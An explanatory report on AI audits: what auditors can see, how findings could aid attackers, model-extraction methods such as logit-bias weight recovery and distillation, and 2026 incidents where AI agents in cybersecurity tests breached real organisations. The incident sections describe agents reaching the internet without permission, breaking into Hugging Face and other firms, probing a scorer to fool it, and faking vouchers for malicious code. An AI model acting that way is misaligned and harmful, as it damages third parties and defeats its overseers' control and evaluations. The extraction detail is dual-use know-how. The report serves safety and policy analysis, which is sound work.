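# AI audits and security: what an audit can expose, and how much of it to disclose

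## What is an AI audit, and what in it could help an attacker?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of its developer's practices, against a stated question or standard. The auditor, a person or organization outside the developer, might check whether a hiring program treats men and women alike, or whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. The auditor needs access to things the developer normally keeps private, and learns where the system is weak. Either that access or knowledge of the weaknesses could help an attacker.

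People in the field use different terms for this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification (checking whether a particular claim is true) from evaluation (measuring what a system can do or how it behaves), and an audit can draw on both. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* groups all these activities under "third-party AI assessment". Companies and journalists mostly speak of "evaluators". CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as a new class of professionals that policymakers increasingly turn to.

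### Who does the auditing

Developers test their own models too, usually with far better access than any outsider gets. But they also want to launch on time, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. An outsider is freer to report bad news and may think of tests that nobody inside had considered. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed.

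A few private organisations do much of the other work. METR, a nonprofit, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before their release in 2026, and it also reviews Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of outside help: teams that run their own evaluations, reviewers who check the company's methods, and subject experts who try the model on tasks from their own field. Outside auditors still depend on the company in some ways. OpenAI, for example, offers to pay all three groups, whatever they find, and it reviews and approves what they publish.

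Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo, itself an auditor, argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. The alternative is an embedded evaluator, an outside auditor who works inside the developer's premises or systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI followed in November by giving access to staff from four organisations. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered this access much narrower. For example, none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

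### What an auditor can see

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. For example, developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests or add a filter that checks its answers.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the weights, the architecture (the design of the network) and the activations (the values the network computes as it runs). Outside-the-box access is access to documents, training data, source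 code, internal test results, and staff who can answer questions. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, for example, it drew on unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Deeper access lets an auditor find more, but Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside assessors still had only the access available to any member of the public.

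Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and hires an auditor to find out whether it could give an untrained person useful help with a chemical weapon. The company gives the auditor one access key to the public version and another to a version that answers every request. OpenAI has given biology and cybersecurity testers similar access to models without the usual safeguards, so that they could measure what the models can do. The company also hands over a description of its output filter, some facts about how it trained the model, and a sample of real conversations from an earlier product. The auditor brings 200 test questions with a marking guide. After four weeks, the auditor has found three ways of phrasing a request that get past the safeguards.

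### Four routes out

Anyone with a key to a version of the chatbot that has no safeguards can get harmful help without clever phrasing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical malicious auditor who uses such a version for help with a cyberattack. A thief who stole the key from an honest auditor could do the same. The company can cancel a key, but it can't take back a copy of the model's weights. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, only unrestricted white-box access lets an auditor make such a copy. The exposure grows gradually between these two extremes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes stronger access as bringing the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, given unlimited money and computing power.

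Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and interfaces that let an auditor run analyses without direct access to the weights. They consider leaks of proprietary information unlikely. They base these views largely on practice in other industries, which is encouraging but isn't evidence from AI audits themselves.

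More people usually see an audit's findings than get the auditor's access, because an audit is meant to inform others. How much a finding would help an attacker depends on its detail. An attacker who reads that "the filter fails on some questions about chemistry" learns only that searching for those questions might work. An attacker who has the exact phrasing can use it without any technical skill. But the company's engineers need the same phrasing to reproduce and fix the fault, so making the full report harmless would also make it less useful to them. Some developers already withhold their detailed accounts of how someone might use a model to help carry out a chemical, biological or nuclear attack, and Brundage and colleagues expect developers to withhold more of this kind of information as criminals and states misuse AI.

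An audit's findings could also help an attacker inside the company. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later, with a colleague from Redwood Research, spent another three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities in both. If a list of those vulnerabilities leaked, a dishonest employee could use it, and conceivably so could an AI agent that came across it.

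Both the developer and someone seeking a weapon could exploit an audit's test questions and methods. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers on exactly those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. The public then gets a clean report on an unsafe product, even though no security breach has occurred. For someone seeking a weapon, questions written by experts show which steps the experts consider important, and the marking guide contains the right answers. An attacker can also take requests that worked on one chatbot and try them on another. But if the tests are kept secret, other researchers cannot check them. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but also want audit criteria protected against gaming. A fixed list of questions probably can't meet both aims for long.

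All of this material sits on the auditor's laptops, in its cloud accounts and in the heads of its staff. An auditor that works for several developers holds secrets from each of them, generally without a large company's security department. METR (2026) has described two attacks on its own systems. In March, intruders got into a web application that a researcher had left exposed, took a key to publicly available models, and used it to consume about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, hackers probed METR's public services and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. They appeared to want money, and possibly access to frontier models (the most capable ones). METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information. But during the same period, a bug in its public viewer for test transcripts made some output from private models accessible to anyone who found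 the bug.

Staff can also give away confidential information indirectly. In an account of how it protects such information, METR (2026) warns employees about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, bets on public prediction markets, and telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a given model, since a listener can use that to work out which models it does have access to. Its researchers refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, even among colleagues who know which model is meant. An auditor's employee may also unintentionally carry know-how from one client to another, a risk that Charnock and colleagues also mention. This would benefit the first client's competitors, who are a different kind of threat from someone who wants a chemical weapon.

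### Security secrets, trade secrets and personal data

The word "confidential" tends to blur that difference. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes the company's finances, customers, suppliers and research, the auditor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay covered for as long as they remain trade secrets. The length of protection therefore depends on commercial value, and a method of defeating a safeguard would get the longer term only if it counted as a trade secret.

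METR's ranking of the data it holds has a similar slant. It puts keys to models without their normal safeguards in the second-highest of its four classes. The highest class is for sensitive intellectual property and business information, such as training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR calls the scheme simplified. The order makes sense for an organisation that has to keep its clients' trust, but a member of the public would probably rank the keys above the business information.

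Audit material can be sorted by who is harmed if it leaks. A security secret is information that makes a harmful act easier, such as a password, a gap in a company's defences, or a phrasing that gets past a filter. Leaking it can harm people who have no connection to the company. A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not have it, and leaking it harms the company and its investors. Personal data is information about identifiable people, such as users whose conversations end up in an audit file, and leaking it harms those people.

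A developer may have good reason to guard all three, but only with security secrets can openness and secrecy each endanger the public. Personal data raises little conflict, because an auditor can nearly always report a flaw without naming the users involved. With trade secrets, the public's interest in knowing competes with a company's interest in its profits, which is an ordinary problem of business regulation. Anthropic makes roughly this distinction in explaining why it doesn't publish everything about its safety work. It says some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

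Some things belong in two categories. The weights, for example, are the company's most valuable property and, for a capable enough model, dangerous in the wrong hands. Embarrassment to the company belongs in none of the categories. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage next to help for adversaries among the risks of deeper access, but a company's reputation may suffer because the public has learned something it ought to know.

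At the end of the invented audit, the auditor holds the following.

| What the auditor holds | Worth to an attacker | Kind of secret |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the chatbot in its public form | Little beyond free use and an early look | Mainly trade |
| Key to the version that answers everything | Very high until the company cancels it | Security |
| Description of the output filter | High: it saves much trial and error | Security, partly trade |
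| The three phrasings that work | Very high until the company fixes the fault, and perhaps useful against other chatbots | Security |
| Transcripts of the harmful answers | High, and a fix to the chatbot does not reduce it | Security |
| The 200 questions and the marking guide | Moderate to an attacker; high to a developer who wants to pass the next audit | Security |
| The overall result: safeguards failed in three ways | Almost nothing | None |
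| Model size, training cost and release date | Almost nothing, though a competitor would pay for them | Trade |
| Sample of real users' conversations | Nothing towards a weapon; some use for fraud or blackmail | Personal data |

The auditor in this case never had the model's weights, which would have been the most useful item on the list to an attacker. The overall result is the least useful to an attacker, and it is what a customer or regulator would most want to read.

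### The dilemma

The three phrasings are the hardest finding to decide how to disclose. If the auditor reports them only to the company, whether the fault gets fixed depends on the company's goodwill and launch schedule. Regulators won't know what to ask about, and other developers, whose chatbots may fail in the same way, won't know where to look. Keeping the phrasings private also protects people only until somebody else finds them. But if the auditor publishes them before the company fixes the filter, anyone can use them, including people who would never have found them alone.

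Something similar happened to METR, an auditor. An independent researcher found a bug in its transcript viewer and reported it privately. METR took the faulty service offline and paid the researcher a bounty. It had already switched the service off once, during the May attack, but restored it without noticing the bug, so without the researcher's report the bug could well have gone unfixed. An immediate public announcement might have alerted the hackers to the bug, which they had apparently missed when they tried that part of the site.

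A private warning worked because METR wanted to fix the vulnerability and could do so by turning something off. The chatbot company might dispute the finding, or block the three phrasings without fixing the underlying weakness. The auditor would then have to choose between keeping quiet and going public, and it may not be allowed to go public. OpenAI's published terms require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

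## Can an auditor's access be used to copy or attack the model?

The auditor in the invented case never held the chatbot's weights, so it could not copy them directly. But a model's answers depend on its weights, and someone who collects enough answers can use them to rebuild all or part of the model, which is called model extraction. The clearest technical demonstrations date from 2018 to 2024, and providers have since changed the interface that the best-known one relied on. By 2026, the copying that most worried developers was done through ordinary customer accounts, which raises the question of what an auditor's access adds.

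### Working backwards to the last layer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. To get the scores, it first condenses the prompt x into a list of h numbers, g(x). It then multiplies that list by a table of weights, W, which has one row for each token and one column for each of the h numbers:

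z = W g(x)

Here z is the full list of scores and h is the model's hidden width. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. For example, the open model LLaMA 7B has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to extract weights from commercial models.

A toy model with a five-word vocabulary and a width of two shows how. An outsider sends it three prompts and sees the scores in the last three columns of the table below, but not the rows of W.

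| Word | Row of W | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| sat | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| ran | 2, 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| the | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | −3 |

Inside the model, g(x) is (2, 1) for prompt A, (1, 3) for B and (4, 7) for C. The outsider doesn't know these values, but can try to write column C as a mix of columns A and B. The first two rows give 2a + b = 4 and a + 3b = 7, so a = 1 and b = 2. The same mix also gives the other three scores in column C, which would be very unlikely if the width were three or more. The column for any further prompt would also be a mix of A and B. In linear algebra terms, the matrix of stacked answers has rank two, which equals the hidden width.

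Together, columns A and B equal W multiplied by a two-by-two matrix G, whose columns are the hidden lists (2, 1) and (1, 3). The outsider can't undo G without seeing those lists. For prompt C, multiplying W by (4, 7) gives the same scores as multiplying the matrix formed by columns A and B by (1, 2). Carlini and colleagues proved that, for the usual design of language model, the scores alone are enough to recover W only up to a linear change of this kind.

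In a real model, no column is a perfect mix of the others, because rounding errors blur the pattern. So the researchers measured how much each additional independent direction contributed to the stacked answers, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On the smallest version of GPT-2, which has an official width of 768, it came at 757, since the model used only 757 dimensions.

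Commercial interfaces did not show all the scores. OpenAI's showed probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. Logit bias has legitimate uses, such as banning a word or keeping answers in a fixed format. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores a few tokens at a time by combining logit bias with the visible probabilities. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five models.

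| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. To protect the weights, the researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage and deleted the data afterwards.

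These sums are small, but the attack recovered little of the model. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer, W, would hold about 131 million of some 7 billion weights, or less than 2 percent, and it cannot run on its own. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because the calculation there is not linear. The model's width does hint at its total size, which OpenAI keeps private, so the attack mainly leaked trade secrets.

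### What the providers switched off

A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how the team developed and disclosed its method. The team had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when it realised the method would work on commercial models. In December it notified every service it knew to be vulnerable and several that were not. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team then published its work.

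Both companies limited queries that combine logit bias with visible probabilities. The attack still works without that combination, but the researchers estimate that it costs about ten times as much. The other defences they considered also had drawbacks. Adding noise to the scores, for instance, makes the model less useful, and a cap on suspicious queries only works if the company tracks queries across all its users, which threatens their privacy. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it had nothing to fix.

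Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same leak independently and thought providers might want to keep it. The set of score columns a model can produce works like a fingerprint, because retraining the model changes it. When the researchers compared successive saved versions of a small open model, an output fitted only the version that produced it. An outsider could use the fingerprint to tell whether a company had retrained its model or only changed the hidden instructions it adds to every prompt. The fingerprint could also expose a company secretly reselling somebody else's open model.

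After an audit, a regulator could use this to check that the model on sale was still the one the auditor had tested, without seeing any weights. When the providers restricted the interface, they took the easy version of that check away from honest auditors as well as thieves. Finlayson and colleagues judged that the benefits of the leak outweighed the harm to providers, and on the evidence from 2024 they were probably right. The providers may have been guarding against a better attack, which is reasonable, but outsiders bore much of the burden.

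Withholding the widths didn't achieve much either. OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. In the same month, Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo. They measured about 4,600 and guessed that the true figure was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers would push the measurement up.

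Later work has found smaller leaks in the scores that interfaces still show. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) shows that 20 log-probabilities from one query are enough to tell which number format a model uses. OpenAI's GPT-4 was found to use 32-bit numbers for its scores, and GPT-4o 16-bit ones. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a leak more relevant to privacy, in which the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes that the query had not asked about.

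### Explanations of decisions

An auditor checking whether a lending program discriminates will ask why it refused particular people. One common explanation uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Suppose a program computes a credit score as three times income minus two times debt. Its gradient is (3, −2) for every applicant, so one explanation reveals the entire program.

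In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) tested how much easier gradient explanations make it to copy more complicated models. They trained image classifiers, then trained copies to match either the originals' answers alone or their answers and gradients together. For the simplest network, which classified handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, one explanation was as useful for copying as 784 ordinary answers. Copying a small network with several layers to 95 percent accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. For two larger networks that classified colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Blurring the explanations, as some products do to make them easier to read, gave practically no protection against copying.

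The interface in these experiments was hypothetical and the networks were small. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why this kind of exact copying does not scale to commercial language models, including the models' size and their use of tokens as inputs. A chatbot's written explanations don't reveal gradients either. The results matter more for the small scoring programs that banks and employers use, whose decisions are also the ones people most often want explained.

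Explanations that leave out gradients can still expose the model. A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have changed the decision, such as an extra $2,000 of income. Each one marks a point near the boundary between yes and no, and *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows how to rebuild a model from enough of them. This usually leaks a trade secret, although applicants could also use a copied model to game the real one.

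### Text from the training data

Models memorise some of the text they learn from, which can include personal data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tried to extract such text from ChatGPT. When they used standard methods, only 0.02 percent of the output matched known web text. ChatGPT looked more private than any earlier model they had tested, and an auditor who used only these methods would have given it a clean report.

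The researchers then found a type of prompt that made the model stop replying like a chatbot and produce raw text. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, including the personal details of dozens of people. They checked the output against nine terabytes of text from the web and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, so they missed any memorised text that wasn't in that collection. This type of prompt did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

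The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited 90 days before publishing. In early August, before they told OpenAI, several other people independently found the underlying trick, but none of them realised that the strange output was training data. The delay in publication therefore did more to hide the fact that the trick exposed training data than to hide the trick itself.

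### Copying through ordinary accounts

A competitor can copy much of what a model can do without its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. The copy won't match the original on every input, but it may be good enough to sell. In the blog version of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini's team wrote that distilling a commercial model would generally cost no less than training one's own, but that view now looks wrong.

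Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign, in which people linked to Alibaba had allegedly used some 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might need.

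Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made a broader accusation in September 2026. Their joint advisory on distillation names six Chinese firms and calls distillation the core of those firms' development strategy. The firms allegedly reached American models through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions. None of these routes involves an auditor. The campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which began by early July 2026, did not involve one either. Its operators manipulated conversations, without breaking into any database, to try to obtain the private reasoning that OpenAI's models produce while working through a task.

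Distillation can take business from the original developer and endanger the public, because whoever makes the copy decides whether it refuses harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), companies have released distilled models close to the frontier without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to stress this danger, but the danger can still be real. Anthropic also reports early evidence that its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

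Some defences against copying could interfere with an audit. The agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. An auditor may want to buy an ordinary account under another name, so that the company can't prepare for the test. The auditor would then send thousands of systematic questions from a new account. If the company altered its answers in response, the auditor might report on behaviour that no real customer sees. The auditor could avoid this by telling the company about the account, but then the company could prepare for the test.

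### What an auditor can do that a customer can't

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that even a customer's access can be enough to reverse-engineer features of a model, extract training data and distil the model. A developer that refuses an auditor deeper access for fear of copying should therefore be able to explain what the auditor could do that an ordinary paying customer can't.

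An auditor's account may be useful to someone copying a model because the developer watches it less closely. Auditors have to ask harmful questions, so a developer may switch off the monitoring that would normally block their accounts, and raise their usage limits. As developers get better at spotting fake accounts, an exempt account becomes more valuable to a thief. The key stolen from METR gave access only to models that anyone could have paid to use, but a similar key to an unreleased model would have given a copier access that wasn't yet for sale.

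The developer can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries. If the hypothetical auditor asked each of its 200 questions 100 times, it would need 20,000 exchanges. The campaign that Anthropic described to the senators used more than 1,400 times as many. A limit near the auditor's real needs would allow the full audit and prevent anyone holding the key from copying the model on that scale.

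Grey-box access reduces the number of queries needed to extract a model's last layer. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 2 million queries to find ada's width through the customer interface. If they had seen all the scores, slightly more than 1,024 answers would have been enough. A developer that shows an auditor every score gives one user roughly the access that Google and OpenAI restricted for everyone in 2024. But the attack still yields only one layer, which any customer could once have extracted from the smaller models for a few dollars.

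Gradients give an attacker more help. Someone looking for an input that makes a model misbehave normally has to guess, look at the answer and guess again. A gradient shows which changes to the input would move the output towards the one they want, so a computer can use it to guide the search. For a small image classifier, an outsider can approximate a gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which takes several hundred queries. A chatbot's input consists of tokens, which can't change by tiny amounts, and Carlini and colleagues consider the approximation infeasible there. Customers therefore have no good substitute for real gradients, although they can try inputs developed on an open model. Casper and colleagues conclude that attacks using a model's internals are more efficient and find unusual failures more reliably, which is also why auditors want this kind of access.

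An auditor can use gradients without holding the weights if the developer runs the calculations on its own machines. Handing over the weights is much riskier. A thief can copy them without removing or damaging the original file, so the developer may not notice the theft. Most of the controls described above, such as account bans, query limits, monitoring and output filters, operate on the developer's servers and don't apply to a stolen copy. Whoever has the copy can also retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests.

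A developer can't cancel leaked weights the way it can cancel a stolen key. Deleting one copy doesn't prove there are no others, and a court order binds only the people the court can reach. If the developer later fixes a dangerous flaw in the model its customers use, the stolen copies will still have that flaw.

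## Has an audit or safety test ever caused a real breach?

Yes, this happened more than once in 2026. In the worst cases, someone was testing whether an AI model could carry out a cyberattack, and the model attacked a real organisation. Nobody stole anything from an auditor, and the breaches did not come through any of the four routes described so far (an auditor's access, findings, test questions or own systems).

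These tests used agents, models that work through a long task by themselves. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so a mistake in the set-up was much more dangerous than it would be in an audit of, say, a hiring program.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July.

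The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including a large file from a user's account. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions over roughly two and a half days. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, and that they found some 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

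Hugging Face was the main victim, though its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The agents also got into four accounts on four other online services, according to OpenAI (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that they broke into OpenAI's own research systems too, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

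Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. It had also missed earlier signs. In May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decided that the run could continue.

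OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The model taking a test can exploit its marking guide, just as a developer or a weapon-maker can, so anyone who stores such material is a possible target. The agents also took private files belonging to CyberGym, another cybersecurity test. Hugging Face has since published a note telling AI agents that CyberGym is freely available elsewhere and that there is "no need to hack us" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*).

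OpenAI was testing its own models on its own computers, with no outside auditor involved, and would have done so even if nobody had ever asked for an audit. The breach is a strong reason to run such tests more safely, but not to keep outsiders away from models.

### One auditor, four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. This time an outside auditor was involved, because Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, had built the test environments. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

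In one test, the made-up target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from that company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security firm, and the model then entered that firm's systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the company was real.

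The earliest of these breaches took place in April, and Anthropic discovered all three on 24 July. By the end of that month it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth breach, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. It also added that the model had deleted some records belonging to the company with the unlucky name.

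Three more developers reported breaches from tests that Irregular ran. The table draws on statements by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) and reports by The News, Willison, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

| Developer | What its models did | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into outside organisations' systems in four incidents | 30 July, and later for the fourth |
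| OpenAI | Exploited a flaw in a real website that shared a name with the made-up target | 4 August |
| Meta | Exploited a flaw in another company's service and reportedly altered its internal systems | 5 August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems in May, and stopped each time on finding that the company was real | 18 September |

Google had known about the breaches since July but confirmed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. It said they had not warranted disclosure because the model had done no harm. If other companies apply the same standard, the public record of such breaches is incomplete.

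Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which its engineers picked a company name without noticing that it matched a real web address. That fits OpenAI's case and one of Anthropic's. But Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the open internet connection can explain all of them and the name can't. Irregular's mistake affected all four developers because it was the auditor for each of them.

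Irregular says that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations involve such an incident. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500. The risk in any single run is low, but testers repeat these exercises many thousands of times, so even a very rare failure is likely to happen eventually.

In July, Anthropic described the breaches mainly as operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation, but after a longer analysis it concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. When its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented the breaches, but it would also have hidden this behaviour, which Anthropic's own pre-release tests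 had failed to reveal. This doesn't justify what happened to the victims, but it does suggest that auditors should test for the behaviour deliberately, in a sealed copy of the internet.

### A test with the internet left on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government auditor, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

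AISI has found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss rather than a breach. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. About 8 percent of runs went wrong, a far higher share than in Irregular's tests, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successes, and it tested one hard exercise in which some of the instructions had wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

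The timing is harder to excuse, because AISI began this evaluation four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough.

After these incidents Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions on which it resumed them:

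- Agents get no internet access by default, and the auditor checks the isolation before every evaluation.
- The auditor confirms that someone could solve the task by permitted means.
- The instructions forbid the agent to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none.
- A monitor watches each run as it happens and ends it if the agent goes out of bounds.

These conditions seem sensible, and most of them would hinder an auditor's work very little. The exception is the ban on internet access, which makes a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need a controlled connection because real attackers have one, and Anthropic will consider exceptions. This trade-off is about how people run tests. Cutting passages from public reports or withholding documents from auditors would not have prevented any of these breaches.

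Not every such incident came from a test, either. Willison's list for the autumn includes OpenAI agents that edited pages on Wikipedia and other wikis, probably while they were in training. Developers train models whether or not anyone audits them, so incidents during training aren't evidence against auditing.

### Access in the wrong hands

In the next case, access alone could have caused harm. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at cyberattacks for general release, and offered it to a limited number of companies for testing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source, backed by documents, screenshots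 and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity.

The group apparently got in partly through a contractor's access. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an outside contractor. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement, quoted by The Next Web, that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the intruders had gone beyond it. devtake's *A Discord group guessed Anthropic's URL pattern and walked into Claude Mythos* (2026) adds that details leaked from Mercor, a data contractor, helped the group work out where to find the model. If so, a leak at one contractor helped people misuse access at another, but the evidence for Mercor's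 role is much weaker than the evidence for the insider's.

The contractor may not have been auditing anything, but an auditor's employee with a key to an unreleased model could do what this person reportedly did, and better-sealed tests would not stop them. The remedy is to give fewer people access, tie each account to a named person, log its use and cancel it quickly. Much the same precautions are needed against thefts like that of METR's key in March.

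### Attacks that start from a published report

None of the breaches described above began with a published audit report. This is only weak evidence that such reports are safe to publish, because attackers rarely say where they got an idea and victims often can't tell. Anthropic had complete transcripts of what its models had done and still took about seven months to find the January breach. An investigator with only the traces on a victim's server would find it much harder to connect an attack to something the attacker had read. Few public audit reports contain enough detail to be useful to an attacker, so we can't infer much from their record about what would happen if auditors published working attack methods.

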